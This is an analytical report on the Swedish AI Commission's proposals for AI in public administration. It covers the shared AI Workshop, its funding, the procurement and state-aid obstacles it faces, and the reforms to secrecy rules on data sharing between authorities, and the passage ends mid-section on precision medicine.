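# The Svanberg AI Commission's proposals for AI in Sweden's public sector

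## What was the commission, and what did it propose for the public sector?

The Swedish government appointed the AI Commission, a committee of inquiry, on 7 December 2023 to propose how the country could safely and sustainably develop and use more AI. Its chair was Carl-Henric Svanberg, a former chief executive of the telecoms company Ericsson and the lock maker Assa Abloy. In November 2024 the AI Commission (2024) published *The AI Commission's Roadmap for Sweden* (the Roadmap), with 75 proposals on subjects from electricity supply to doctoral training. The chapter on public administration contains the most expensive single item of the first five years, a shared "AI Workshop" in which public bodies would develop, run and reuse AI services.

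The government had asked for the report by 1 July 2025. The commission delivered it about seven months early because its members thought the political decisions were urgent and wanted the proposals funded in the spring budget of 2025. The early delivery left much of the work unfinished. Only 24 of the 75 proposals have their own cost estimate, and another 12 are requests for further inquiries.

Svanberg's ten fellow members came from research, business and the public sector. One of them, the IT director Marcus Matteby, had co-written a study of how Swedish municipalities digitalise. The commission also recruited seven "high-level experts". Two of them had a direct stake in the public-sector proposals, because the commission later proposed that their agencies build and run the AI Workshop. Katrin Westling Palm was then director-general of the Tax Agency, and Nils Öberg was director-general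 of the Social Insurance Agency, which pays benefits such as sick pay and parental allowance.

The choice was reasonable in that few public bodies have modern infrastructure and experience of providing IT to others, and an earlier inquiry had already picked the same two agencies, along with two more, to run shared IT services for the state. Still, the diagram that structures the public-sector chapter comes from the Social Insurance Agency, and the Roadmap's list of experts gives both advisers the title "Director-General" without naming their agencies, so a reader who did not know their names would miss the connection.

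### A state built on delegation

Swedish ministries are small, and agencies carry out most of the state's work. The government decides an agency's task and budget, but the constitution bars ministers from deciding individual cases. The AI Commission counted some 367 agencies, 21 regions and 290 municipalities. Regions run healthcare, while municipalities run schools, social services and elderly care. Both govern themselves and levy their own taxes. Dorotea, a small northern municipality, has basically the same duties as Stockholm. Together, state and local bodies spend SEK 2,841 billion a year, about half of GDP, and employ 1.5 million people, around 30 per cent of everyone in work.

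The commission thought this model worked well for Sweden in normal times but badly when a technology affects every sector at once. An agency has a clear mandate in its own field but a much weaker one outside it. Responsibility for AI was spread across many ministries, and public bodies tended to wait for directives, guidance or money, or built separate systems that could not communicate with each other. The commission compared the remedy to a hospital switching to emergency management for a limited period. It also had a recent precedent in cybersecurity, where the government had required more than 100 agencies to report on their work and then placed the national centre under a single agency.

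As evidence for this diagnosis, the commission reports "almost total agreement" that delegation has its limits here, but this reflects the views of people it met in over 200 meetings, and it offers no comparison with the use of AI in government in more centralised countries. It also cites a 2022 study by the Swedish Agency for Public Management, from which it concludes that cross-sector work inside the Government Offices is difficult and needs political support, clear governance and sufficient resources. This supports the diagnosis, but the commission's own solution could run into the same difficulties, since the experience comes from earlier attempts at the kind of coordination it wanted.

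### The economic case

The AI Commission starts with Sweden's ageing population. It says the number of Swedes over 80 will grow by 49 per cent during the 2020s, while the number of working age will grow by 4 per cent. It then makes a more dramatic claim, that "within a few years" the public sector must deliver 125 per cent of today's welfare with 75 per cent of today's staff.

To produce 25 per cent more with 25 per cent fewer employees, each employee would have to produce two-thirds more than now (1.25 / 0.75 = 1.67). That would require productivity growth of a little over 5 per cent a year for ten years, or almost 11 per cent a year for five. If the claim covers all 1.5 million public employees, the sector would lose 375,000 of them, while the working-age population would grow slightly according to the commission's own figures.

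The Roadmap's summary presents the figure as an estimate, but the public-sector chapter introduces it with the words "Research shows". The footnote cites a 2024 report by Torell, Berbyuk-Lindström and Magnusson on digitalisation and governance in Halmstad, a municipality on the west coast. (Magnusson is also Matteby's co-author on the study of municipalities.) A report on how one municipality runs its digitalisation is a weak basis for a national forecast of welfare needs and staffing, and the commission gives neither a base year nor an end date. The pressure from an ageing population is real, but the 125/75 formula is better read as a slogan for that pressure than as a measurement of it.

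The other headline figure is an estimated saving of SEK 140 billion a year, about 5 per cent of public spending, from fully introducing AI in public administration. It comes from a 2020 calculation by the Agency for Digital Government (Digg), which guides public-sector digitalisation, and the consulting firm McKinsey. The calculation is based on the AI services that existed then, before the current generation of language models, so the commission reasons that the potential must have grown. However, the calculation leaves out implementation costs. The commission calls the estimate rough and highly uncertain. Elsewhere in the Roadmap, it gives no total for the savings from its own proposals because it found no sufficiently reliable figures.

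The commission's fallback argument is that even a very cautious estimate of the potential would justify large investments. This is reasonable on the numbers, since the proposals in the public-sector chapter would cost an average of SEK 441 million a year, around 0.3 per cent of the supposed SEK 140 billion. However, that budget covers central infrastructure and guidance, and each agency or municipality would also have to pay for staff time, new routines and the replacement of old systems. An hour saved also has financial value only if the employer cuts a post or uses the hour for something else. The government later made the same case in *Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026), but wrote only that the public sector could save "several billion kronor annually".

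### Seven proposals, one of them large

The commission's list for the public sector has seven entries, with these costs over the first five years:

| Proposal | Who would act | Cost, SEK million |
|---|---|---|
| AI Workshop, with a visiting AI Task Force and help to connect | Social Insurance Agency and Tax Agency | 2,145 |
| A track for public bodies in the regulatory sandbox, where a regulator guides an organisation through the legal questions a new system raises | Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) | 40 |
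| Guidance on using AI | Digg | 20 |
| National coordination of AI in healthcare | eHealth Agency | 0 |
| A single portal for questions about AI | To be investigated along with the AI Workshop | 0 |
| Ethical guidelines, where needed | Agencies, each in its own field | 0 |
| A review of rules that hinder digital working | Government and agencies | 0 |
| Total | | 2,205 |

The total is about 19 per cent of the SEK 11,507 million that the AI Commission wanted for the whole Roadmap over five years. Only frontier research, at SEK 3,275 million, would receive more. The AI Workshop accounts for 97 per cent of the money in the public-sector chapter. Measures listed at zero in the table may still cost money, because the commission expected agencies to absorb some costs in their ordinary budgets, counted others under a different proposal, and left some to inquiries whose results might need funding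 later.

The chapter's proposals also depend on others elsewhere in the report. Public bodies could share little through the AI Workshop without changes to the rules on secrecy and personal data, which are proposed in a separate chapter on data. The only priced item in that chapter costs SEK 4 million a year. The commission stressed these connections, warning that carrying out half the proposals would not produce half the effect. This advice is awkward for a government, because the cheap legal changes take years of inquiry and legislation, while the expensive infrastructure can start with a budget decision.

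### A task force and a ranking

To get its proposals carried out, the commission wanted a task force in the Prime Minister's Office, costing SEK 35 million a year. This is separate from the AI Task Force in the table, whose experts would visit public bodies that lack AI skills. A state secretary, the political official directly below a minister, would chair it. Its staff would include specialists in AI technology, data, law, security and international negotiation. They would prepare a national AI strategy for a government decision in spring 2025, follow the work across the ministries and publish an annual report. After five years the government would evaluate whether responsibility for AI could return to the regular government organisation.

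The proposal was modest compared with the problems the commission had diagnosed. The commission described the task force as a "bridge" between politicians and the officials who handle the separate issues, and proposed no other changes to the organisation of the Government Offices. The task force would have had no budget beyond its running costs and no power over agencies. Yet the OECD work that the commission cites in support lists clear mandates and the right support, such as budgets or access to data, among the conditions for steering from the centre. Being close to the prime minister would still have given the task force some influence when ministries disagreed.

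The commission chose to measure progress with the Global AI Index, a ranking of 83 countries by the British news company Tortoise Media. Sweden fell from 17th place in 2023 to 25th in 2024. Part of the fall came from a new weighting that favours large countries, although Denmark and Finland, which are smaller, fell less. Sweden's worst category was political governance, where it came 57th with 23 points out of 100, while tenth place required 59. The commission set a target for Sweden to reach the top ten by 2030, both in this category and overall.

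A government can move toward this target largely through formal measures. The indicators measure whether a country has an AI strategy, whether its head of state or government has signed it, whether it contains measurable goals, and whether the country has earmarked money and a minister for AI. Saudi Arabia ranked first. A rise in this category would show that Sweden had acquired the structures the commission asked for, but almost nothing about whether a benefits office or a hospital had got better at using AI. The commission cautioned that climbing the rankings was not an end in itself.

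### From Roadmap to strategy

The government first sent the Roadmap out for consultation (*remiss*), the Swedish procedure in which agencies, local governments and organisations comment in writing on an official report. TechSverige, the trade body for technology companies, complained in *The government has received the roadmap and consultation responses* that this had often only delayed the work, since many proposals needed a further inquiry and then a second consultation anyway. TechSverige also backed the task force in the Prime Minister's Office.

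The job of writing the strategy went instead to a new AI secretariat at the Ministry of Finance. By the autumn of 2025, the trade body TechSverige was pointing out in *Under construction* that the strategy would arrive little more than six months before the next election, too late for the government to do anything meaningful under it in that term. TechSverige's members sell AI to public bodies and have an interest in speed, but the timetable supports the criticism. The commission had wanted a strategy and funding in the spring of 2025, and the strategy came in 2026, with forewords signed by Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson and Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration.

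In it, the government adopted the commission's ambition for Sweden to be among the world's top ten AI nations and added its own, to be "world-leading" in the use of AI in public administration. The government named the Roadmap as one of two foundations, alongside a general digitalisation strategy, and set 2030 as the date for a fully operational AI Workshop.

The specific measures are in an annex, the Government Offices of Sweden's *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy*. It says the government adopted most of them in 2025 and that they address "major parts" of the commission's proposals. This is accurate for the two largest items in the public-sector chapter. The government commissioned the AI Workshop from the two agencies the Roadmap had named and funded them, and it raised IMY's appropriation so that the sandbox could help public administration use AI. The link to the commission's proposals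 is weaker for guidance. The plan lists guidelines on generative AI that Digg and IMY delivered in January 2025, but the government had ordered them before the Roadmap appeared, and the commission mentions the assignment in a footnote.

Some other entries are older still, including a regional development strategy for 2021–2030 and an energy bill from the spring of 2024. Several others are intentions, such as a policy on cloud services and a new act on making public data systems work together. The action plan is therefore partly a response to the commission and partly a list of what ministries were already doing, so its length is a poor guide to how much of the Roadmap the government had accepted.

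### After the 2026 election

The election of 13 September 2026 put the strategy's future in some doubt. The preliminary count gave the left-wing bloc 176 seats and Kristersson's side 173, according to Brendan Cole's Newsweek report, *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power* (2026). Kristersson resigned and led a caretaker government from 17 September, according to *Statsministern leder en övergångsregering* (2026), published by the Government Offices (Regeringskansliet). The Social Democrat leader Magdalena Andersson failed to assemble a majority, and on 30 November parliament confirmed Kristersson for a second term.

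The prime minister's new cabinet, a minority government, took office on 4 December. The Centre Party has joined the three parties that governed before, the Moderates, Christian Democrats and Liberals. The strategy therefore stands for the time being, because the prime minister who signed it remains, three of the four governing parties adopted it, and no replacement has appeared. The four parties' agreement, Moderaterna's *En samarbetsregering för tillväxt och välfärd* (2026), promises an "offensive agenda for AI" under economic growth, next to tax cuts and simpler rules for companies. Its promise of a more efficient public administration is separate and much vaguer.

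Responsibility for AI has also moved, and the new industry minister, Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist of the Centre Party, now has special charge of it (Cavling, 2026, *Nya näringsministern*). She told the journalist Viggo Cavling that AI was the government's most important issue in the same way as cutting emissions, and that it had to shape everything the government did. Sweden thus has something close to the AI minister that the index rewards. She also has the kind of cross-sector brief the commission found lacking, though she works in a line ministry rather than beside the prime minister.

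The move is less obviously good for the public-sector proposals. Slottner's post and the AI secretariat were both in the Ministry of Finance. The ministry now has only a finance minister and a financial markets minister, according to the cabinet list of 4 December that accompanies Regeringskansliet's *Magnus Demervall* (2026), a page on the new labour minister. An industry minister will naturally look first to companies and growth, so someone else may have to press agencies and municipalities to change how they work. Funding is also uncertain. The government's first test is an amending budget, and Cavling expects its ministers to spend their first weekend in office trying to win the votes of the Sweden Democrats, who are outside the cabinet.

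## How would the shared AI Workshop work, and what has been built?

Swedish public bodies do much of the same administrative work, yet each tends to build or buy its own AI. At least three agencies have worked on separate software for masking personal details in documents: the Tax Agency, the Social Insurance Agency and the National Courts Administration. Smaller bodies can seldom build their own. The AI Commission judged that only a few bodies could afford a secure environment for developing AI, and that requiring every body to build one would take too long and produce solutions of uneven quality. It therefore proposed a shared environment, the AI Workshop.

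The two agencies that the commission wanted to run the workshop, Försäkringskassan (the Social Insurance Agency) and Skatteverket (the Tax Agency), later examined the need for it. Their report, *Svar på regeringsuppdraget att utreda förutsättningarna för en AI-verkstad* (2026), draws on written accounts from 25 state agencies and interviews with five agencies, four regions and five municipalities. Swedish Customs described agencies spending time and money on their own transcription models. Municipalities mostly wanted finished services and complained that every public body has to make its own legal assessment of the same tools. In a small municipality, this work may fall to a single lawyer who also handles every other legal question.

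Some interviewees said that usable data had to come before AI. They also questioned whether the workshop should build services at all, since standardised national services can become slow, expensive projects with results that are hard to use. They suggested that it could mainly scale up what already works. The interviews covered five of Sweden's 290 municipalities, too few to show how common these views are. The demand for ready-made services and legal help is better supported, because state agencies also described it.

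### A shared cloud, a catalogue and a visiting team

The workshop depends on computing capacity for training and running AI models. The commission wanted the two agencies to supply some of it and to connect to outside cloud services for the rest. Under their 2026 design, the agencies run a "community cloud" for public bodies with similar security needs and link it to the public clouds of private companies. Sensitive material stays in the community cloud, but public bodies can use the companies' larger capacity for open or less sensitive material.

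The design depends on what the agencies call *rådighet*, the right and the practical ability to control a service and its data. A public body has little control when a foreign supplier runs the service and stores the data abroad, and much more when it runs its own software in its own Swedish data centre. Försäkringskassan and Skatteverket concede that complete control is almost certainly impossible for a country like Sweden, because it would mean doing without all foreign hardware, software and expertise. They want users to choose a level of control in proportion to the task.

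Users would get three separate environments. In the lab they could try out ideas, but not run live operations. In the development environment they could build and test a service, and in the production environment they could run it if security or control required this. Otherwise they could move the finished service to a private supplier. Encryption and access controls would keep each user's data apart. The agencies also plan to use techniques such as federated learning, in which several bodies train a model together without sharing their raw data.

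A catalogue would offer quality-checked services such as translation, transcription, image analysis and AI assistants. Some would come from the two agencies' own operations and others from private suppliers. The workshop could also take over the maintenance of services that other public bodies had built, unless a licence or third-party right prevented it. The commission wanted users to be able to share models, components and data in the same way.

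Sweden already has a shared digital infrastructure for public administration, called Ena, which Digg manages. It consists of systems, components and standards that let public bodies exchange information with citizens and with each other, but it has no environment for developing or running AI services. The commission expected the workshop to reuse parts of Ena, such as its authentication and authorisation functions.

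New users would get help connecting, including with technical set-up, permissions, security and agreements. Those without AI skills could also call on the AI Task Force. The commission pictured the task force as teams of experts and generalists who would keep their ordinary jobs across the public sector and go out to help when needed. The agencies instead propose a small permanent staff, reinforced by consultants. Borrowing people is difficult because the rules for lending staff between state agencies do not cover municipalities and regions.

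The agencies would also limit the Task Force to questions connected with the workshop, because general AI consultancy could conflict with competition law. This would make the Task Force less useful to a municipality that does not yet know whether AI would help with its problem.

The last part is a single entry point for questions about AI. The commission wanted a portal for everyone, including companies looking for public customers and people choosing what to study. The agencies have planned a narrower site that gathers existing guidance mainly for public bodies and could later give access to the workshop's services. They found that guidance on intellectual property and on models for governing AI was missing, but they want the expert agencies to write it.

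### Two imagined users

In one of two invented cases the commission used to illustrate the workshop, the Task Force first visits a small municipality and helps it work out which services would be useful. The connection support then helps the municipality apply for access and connect securely. The municipality signs an electronic agreement, sees what the services cost and chooses from the catalogue, which includes translation, transcription, masking and interpretation. The commission assumed that the cost for a small user would be low.

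The other case is a region that already uses the workshop and needs a service that does not exist. Its staff check the website to see whether anyone else is working on the problem, and then ask the Task Force for help. They get legal guidance and find other regions and agencies with similar needs. Data are hard to extract from the region's old systems, so the workshop helps set joint requirements for the systems' suppliers. The region then gets a virtual room with basic models and tools, where it can develop the service alone or with the others.

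The municipality's case is much easier to achieve, because a masking service needs only the text the user submits. The region's case depends on extracting data from old systems and perhaps on combining data from several bodies, which secrecy and data protection rules may prevent. It also needs the development and production environments, which come late in the agencies' timetable. Pilot versions would open at the end of 2027 and in early 2028, respectively.

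### Less money than planned

The commission wanted to build the workshop in stages from 2025 to 2029. The infrastructure and the first few services would be set up in the first two years, with full expansion in years three to five. Grants would cover the start-up cost, with loans where appropriate. Later, participants' fees would pay for most of the operation. The fees would depend on each participant's size and use, so that even the smallest could afford to join.

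The work started a year later than the commission had proposed, and with less money. Each of the two agencies received SEK 100 million for 2026, and the government plans to give each the same amount every year from 2027 to 2030. The table compares this funding with the commission's proposal and with what the agencies think the workshop will cost.

| SEK million | Commission, 2025–2029 | Agencies' cost estimate, 2026–2030 | Government funding, 2026–2030 |
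|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 145 | 184 | 200 |
| Year 2 | 500 | 262 | 200 |
| Year 3 | 500 | 345 | 200 |
| Year 4 | 500 | 347 | 200 |
| Year 5 | 500 | 325 | 200 |
| Total | 2,145 | 1,463 | 1,000 |

The government's total is less than half of the commission's figure and SEK 463 million below the agencies' own estimate. That estimate already excludes most of the cost of the Task Force, which the agencies want users to pay. The funding is enough for 2026, but from 2028 it falls short by at least SEK 125 million a year. Parliament decides the budget one year at a time, so the later sums are planned but not yet committed.

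Almost three-quarters of the estimated cost is for staff. Försäkringskassan and Skatteverket expect to need the equivalent of 110 to 160 full-time employees. They estimate that a consultant costs SEK 2 million a year and an employee SEK 1.16 million, so the total will depend heavily on whether they can recruit enough employees. The money is also allocated to each agency separately, and moving it between them would probably require a decision by parliament.

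To close the gap, the agencies want permission to charge fees as early as possible. They warn that other state bodies have run up large deficits by overestimating fee income. The two agencies also have different costs, so they could not charge the same price for the same service if each had to cover its costs in full.

### When a public body has to hold a tender

The fees also create a legal problem. State agencies can obtain services from each other without following the procurement rules, but municipalities, regions and publicly owned companies generally cannot. If the workshop charges them, they have to procure the service, and Försäkringskassan and Skatteverket found no exception that would apply. Only an entirely free service avoids this duty. The Courts Administration could therefore order a paid translation service directly from the workshop, while the municipality of Dorotea would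 have to procure it.

This undermines the commission's funding model. Once the workshop charges fees, the small municipalities it is supposed to help may have to hold tenders, which the workshop could lose to a private company. If it stays free, the state has to keep paying for it. The commission did not address this conflict in its chapter on the public sector. The problem is greatest for the Task Force, because the agencies want to finance it mainly through fees from the start. A municipality that lacks the skills to buy AI would then have to hold a tender for the help it needs, unless the purchase was small enough for a direct award.

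The commission argued that state deliveries to municipalities and regions would not unlawfully restrict competition, because the workshop would meet a need that nobody currently meets, satisfy high security requirements, and strengthen Swedish sovereignty and civil defence.

The agencies are more cautious in their legal analysis. Swedish law can prohibit public bodies from selling in ways that distort competition. The prohibition does not cover the exercise of public authority, trials or services with no equivalent on the market, and a clear basis in statute would reduce the legal risk for other services. The commission's argument therefore seems fairly strong for a secure environment under Swedish control, but much weaker for ordinary translation or transcription, which private companies already sell.

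The agencies have partly accepted this limit. Where the market offers an alternative or a user does not need a high level of control, they plan to help municipalities and regions buy directly from private suppliers. The small municipality in the commission's example might therefore get advice on buying a transcription service instead of the service itself. The agencies, which consulted the trade body TechSverige, say the workshop should complement private companies and not compete with them. Some of the public officials the agencies interviewed worried that a national service could make companies less willing to invest.

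### The risk of unlawful state aid

EU state aid law could have more serious consequences, and the Swedish parliament cannot change it. If the European Commission concluded that the workshop had received unlawful aid, the workshop might have to repay its state funding with interest. The agencies think the workshop meets most of the criteria for state aid, but it remains uncertain whether it counts as an "undertaking", which in EU law means any body that offers goods or services on a market, even without a profit motive.

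Services that public bodies need for their core tasks, and that the market cannot provide securely enough, may fall outside the definition. In decisions on a German and an Italian IT provider, the European Commission accepted that public bodies could cooperate on basic public functions without triggering the aid rules. But both cases concerned education and research, which have a special position in state aid law. The workshop's funding is also far above the ceilings for the existing exemptions.

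Försäkringskassan and Skatteverket recommend that the government contact the European Commission early. This seems the most useful of their legal proposals. If a formal notification led the European Commission to find that the workshop is a non-economic service of general interest, municipalities and regions would not have to procure its services either, and the workshop could charge them fees.

### Who should run it?

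The agencies see three possible long-term forms of organisation: continued cooperation, a single responsible agency, or a state-owned company. A company could protect sensitive information more simply, since its documents are not normally public, but even state agencies would generally have to procure its services. A single agency would avoid many complications of shared responsibility. The legal analysis favours eventually putting one body in charge, whether an agency or a company.

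For now, the agencies prefer to cooperate while each runs its own part. Both would develop the ability to provide all of the workshop's functions, and they would divide the work case by case. They argue that this makes the workshop more robust, since one agency can continue if the other is disrupted. It also means building much of the organisation twice on a budget that is already too small. The two could disagree on whether the same information is secret, and for each AI service they would have to decide which of them is the provider under the EU's AI Act.

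The agencies call the workshop "necessary", but the two directors-general who signed the foreword are former advisers to the commission, so the endorsement is not independent. The commission called expanding the two agencies' capacity cost-effective, but its chapter on the public sector does not compare the cost with that of alternatives.

Whoever runs the workshop needs a clearer legal basis, because the general rules on cooperation between agencies do not cover work outside an agency's own field. The agencies suggest a government order at first and later an act with a supplementary ordinance. The government had asked for any necessary legislative proposals when it ordered the investigation of the workshop on 10 July 2025 (Regeringen, *Uppdrag till Försäkringskassan och Skatteverket att utreda förutsättningarna för en AI-verkstad*, 2025). Six months later, the agencies replied that it was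 too early to write them.

### Help with buying from companies

Public bodies spend almost SEK 700 billion a year on procured goods and services. The commission wanted SEK 500 million a year for the workshop at full scale, but none of the 75 titles in its list of proposals concerns procurement. The National Agency for Public Procurement said in its consultation reply that it was not specifically tasked with supporting IT purchases, although these are among the most complex that public bodies make. The National Audit Office has found that delayed or failed procurements are one of the main reasons agencies' digital projects run late or cost more than planned.

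The Swedish government filled part of this gap by asking the agencies to consider how the workshop could make AI easier to buy. For AI services, the agencies propose a dynamic purchasing system, an electronic list that any qualified supplier can join at any time. A public body then invites offers from the suppliers on the list, which have already passed the basic checks. For infrastructure, where needs are more uniform and change more slowly, the agencies prefer framework agreements. These make each order quicker by fixing many of the terms in advance, but new suppliers cannot join while an agreement is running.

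The state's central purchasing body, Statens inköpscentral, would run both methods, since it already does this kind of work. Municipalities and regions could use them too. They may help more public bodies than the workshop's own services, because they do not depend on the workshop's computing capacity. But the preparations will take about two years, so the agencies do not expect either method to be available before 2028. Until then, they suggest templates and advice for using the existing framework agreements.

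### From a trial to a limited opening

The government ordered the agencies to establish the workshop before it had their answers to these questions. Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försäkringskassan och Skatteverket att etablera en AI-verkstad* (2026) is dated 8 January 2026, four days before the agencies' report, and required a limited version to be in use by 1 July 2026. It let the agencies decide which services they could offer under existing law and with their existing technology and organisation. This was a sensible way to start early, but it postponed the decisions on fees, state aid and organisation.

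The agencies planned a small offering for 2026. Up to ten public bodies could use one to five quality-checked services, and up to five could use the lab. The portal, some advice and the connection support would also start that year. The Task Force would not begin to be set up until 2027, so the first year's plan did not include the visit that opens both of the commission's examples.

If everything goes to plan, at most 100 of Sweden's almost 680 agencies, regions and municipalities will be able to use the catalogue's services by the end of 2028. The agencies behind the timetable call it a hypothesis and say the legal conditions are probably the greatest uncertainty. Supplying state agencies is legally simpler than supplying municipalities and regions, which have the greatest need and may have to wait longest.

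Before the order, the agencies had tested the idea with one small municipality, Mörbylånga, which got access to the Social Insurance Agency's masking service. The service finds and hides names, personal identity numbers, addresses and account numbers in text. Staff could paste in text or upload PDF files, and the service deleted the material after returning the result. The municipality was very positive and stressed that legal advice, agreements, technical connection and practical help all had to work together.

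The trial showed that a municipality can use a state agency's AI service securely. It provides little evidence about demand or savings, because Försäkringskassan and Skatteverket report no figures on use, accuracy or time saved, and chose Mörbylånga partly for its keenness on development. Competition rules that may apply to regular operations also don't apply to a trial. The agencies must report to the government on the workshop's first year by 13 January 2027.

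## What would change in the rules on sharing and opening public data?

To train an AI model to find tumours in X-ray images, developers need many images that experienced radiologists have already assessed. Once a hospital starts using the model, the model needs new images to assess, which the AI Commission calls production data. The training images also have to come from patients similar to the patients it will be used on. In the commission's example, a model trained only on images of men would be of little help in finding cancer in women.

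The commission divides interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together and exchange information, into four layers. A failure in any one of them can stop the exchange. The legal layer concerns whether the law permits the sharing. The organisational layer covers governance and objectives, such as whether anyone has the job of making the data available. The semantic layer requires data to follow common standards, so that two regions mean the same thing when they record a tumour. The technical layer concerns whether the systems can send and receive the data.

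The commission thinks Sweden has unusually good public data. The archives are largely intact because the country has seen little war, and personal identity numbers make it easy to link registers. This also increases the risk to privacy, since anyone with access to several registers can put together a detailed picture of a person's life.

### Secrecy between authorities

The Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act (the Secrecy Act) restricts what public bodies may tell the public and each other. An authority, which here includes municipal and regional bodies, may not normally pass secret information about a person to another authority. The same rule applies between independent branches of one authority. Officials who break it can face criminal charges.

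There are many exceptions. An authority may disclose information if its own work requires it, or if a statute obliges it to supply the information. A general clause also permits some disclosures between authorities when the need obviously outweighs the interest in secrecy. The commission calls the result a patchwork that is hard to interpret. Many of the exceptions also suit individual cases, such as a caseworker's question about one applicant, while AI often needs large amounts of data on a regular basis.

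When the government proposed the Secrecy Act of 1980, it already conceded that secrecy between authorities hampered their cooperation too much and that the question needed more work, according to Regeringen's *Avskaffad sekretess mellan myndigheter och förbättrade möjligheter till informationsutbyte mellan myndigheter* (2026), the instructions for a new inquiry.

The AI Commission wanted to reverse the main rule, so that authorities could share information about people's personal and economic circumstances with each other unless a specific exception kept it secret. The reversal would not open this information to the public or affect secrecy that protects public interests such as national security. Formally, the commission asked only for an inquiry into the change, which would also settle what secrecy protections for individuals should remain. It called the reversal a "paradigm shift" but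 did not say what the exceptions would be, so it is hard to say how much privacy people would lose.

The Social Insurance Agency, whose director-general advised the commission, had already asked the government for an inquiry into abolishing this kind of secrecy. A government inquiry that reported in September 2024 (SOU 2024:63) also preferred the reversal, but found that proposing it was outside its mandate. It argued that authorities now need to share more, that the present rules work badly in practice, and that data protection law has become stronger since 1980. Computer systems can also limit officials' access to what they need and log what they do. These are good reasons to reconsider the rule, though logs help detect misuse only afterwards, and only if someone checks them.

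### A narrower rule became law

The 2024 inquiry instead proposed a general secrecy-breaking provision, which would let authorities share secret information about individuals for certain purposes. According to the AI Commission, these included dealing with fraud and breaches of rules, and handling cases in activities regulated by statute. The inquiry thought the provision might let authorities develop and use AI models more than before. Lundahl (2024), presenting the inquiry's proposal in *Förbättrade möjligheter till informationsutbyte mellan myndigheter*, expected no extra costs for municipalities and regions but said that nobody could estimate the economic effects in advance.

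The government sent its own version to parliament on 28 May 2025 in the bill Regeringen's *Ökat informationsutbyte mellan myndigheter* (2025). Parliament passed it that autumn, and the provision has applied since 1 December 2025. Authorities may now share secret information about individuals when they need to do so for one of these purposes:

- preventing or detecting criminal activity, or investigating crime
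- preventing, detecting or investigating incorrect payments
- preventing, detecting or investigating cheating and breaches of rules.

The list does not include ordinary case handling. An agency may therefore be able to use another agency's data under the new provision for a model that looks for incorrect benefit payments, but it would need a different legal basis for a model that helps caseworkers write decisions.

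Before sharing anything, an authority must weigh the interest that secrecy protects against the need for the information. The test favours sharing, because the authority may refuse only if the reasons for secrecy weigh more. It can also assess a whole category of information at once instead of examining each item, as parliament's Committee on the Constitution (Konstitutionsutskottet) explains in *Ökat informationsutbyte mellan myndigheter* (2025). This goes some way towards the routine exchange that the AI Commission found missing.

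Healthcare is exempt, although the commission had asked the government to consider including it, for example where shared information would help doctors make diagnoses. The government decided that a general breach of healthcare secrecy could damage trust in the health service. It also exempted official statistics, research databases, municipal family counselling and several smaller fields, but included most of the social services and schools. The exemptions for healthcare, statistics and research are a considerable limitation for AI because these fields hold large, carefully organised collections of data.

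The change in the law also does little for the other layers of interoperability. The Tax Agency (Skatteverket) coordinated a joint assignment on using the new legal possibilities against crime and incorrect payments. Its interim report, *Effektiv informationsdelning i arbetet med brott*, found that most of the measures under way or planned were IT development. The final report describes the sharing between authorities as extensive but largely fragmented, manual and inefficient.

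### The privacy objections

The Council on Legislation, whose judges examine draft laws before they go to parliament, objected to the bill. The council asked for concrete cases in which the existing rules had stopped an authority from getting information it needed. It also saw a considerable risk that officials would routinely hand over secret information whenever another authority asked for it.

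The government replied that the inquiry had given examples, such as the need to check that no one received EU money twice for the same thing. It responded to the risk of routine disclosure by saying that authorities could be presumed to ask only for what they legitimately needed. The first answer is somewhat convincing, but the second is weak because the secrecy rule exists partly to protect people when that presumption is wrong.

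In parliament, the Left Party wanted to reject the bill. It warned of an uncontrollable exchange of information and objected that the provision did not say how serious a crime had to be. The Green Party wanted to exempt the social services and schools because children and families might avoid asking for help if they feared others would find out. The Green Party and the Social Democrats also asked for a review of the combined effect on privacy of the many recent laws on information sharing. The committee's majority considered the balancing test and the exemptions sufficient.

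All these objections concerned a provision with limited purposes and many exemptions. They apply more strongly to the AI Commission's reversal, which would require no particular purpose unless the legislator added one.

The commission responded to privacy concerns by arguing that strict rules did little harm when nobody could do much with large amounts of data, but now block useful applications. It also wanted more research on privacy-enhancing technologies, funded through Cybercampus Sweden, a centre for cybersecurity research. These technologies include differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person, and synthetic data, which are artificial records that stand in for real ones. The commission also mentioned federated learning, which the two agencies plan to use in the AI Workshop.

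These techniques can make it safer to train a model, but they help much less once the model is in use, because a doctor making a diagnosis or an official checking a payment needs real data about an identifiable person. The objections in parliament were mostly about using models in this way, so the commission's technical answer largely does not address them.

### An inquiry until 2029

On 3 September 2026, ten days before the election, the government ordered the inquiry that the AI Commission had asked for. The instructions cite the Social Insurance Agency's petition and the 2024 inquiry but do not mention the commission, and they focus mainly on fraud, crime and efficient administration. The inquiry will consider whether to abolish secrecy between authorities where it protects individuals, and whether to exempt some authorities or types of information. Healthcare is under consideration again,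 since the government calls the analysis particularly relevant to secrecy that the existing exceptions do not normally override.

The Swedish government identifies two complications that the Roadmap does not discuss. One is that secrecy rules differ between authorities. Information that is secret at a social services office might have weaker protection, or none, at the authority that receives it, and a member of the public could then ask to see it. The law could prevent this by keeping the original secrecy rules in force after the transfer, or by requiring a balancing test before each transfer.

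The other complication is the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. It requires a legal basis for every use of personal data and generally forbids uses that are incompatible with the purpose for which an authority collected the data. In Sweden, a secrecy-breaking provision often supplies the legal basis for sharing and shows that parliament has accepted the new use. If parliament simply removed the main rule on secrecy, authorities might lose their legal basis for sharing personal data, even though secrecy no longer prevented it. The reversal would therefore also need new data protection rules.

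The final report is due on 15 June 2029, more than four and a half years after the Roadmap. A consultation and a bill would normally follow, so the reversal is very unlikely to take effect before 2030, the year by which the commission wanted Sweden to be among the top ten AI nations.

A smaller change may come sooner. Regeringen's *Ytterligare steg mot ett ökat informationsutbyte mellan myndigheter* (2026), a draft bill of 11 June, describes the complex relationship between secrecy and data protection rules as an obstacle to sharing. Among other things, the bill would let authorities share information that is not secret without waiting for a request.

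### One patient's record and another's treatment

The AI Commission uses precision medicine to show what the present law prevents. In precision medicine, doctors analyse a patient's genes and adapt the treatment to them. Doctors can better judge what a rare genetic variant means if they can see how earlier patients with it responded to different drugs.

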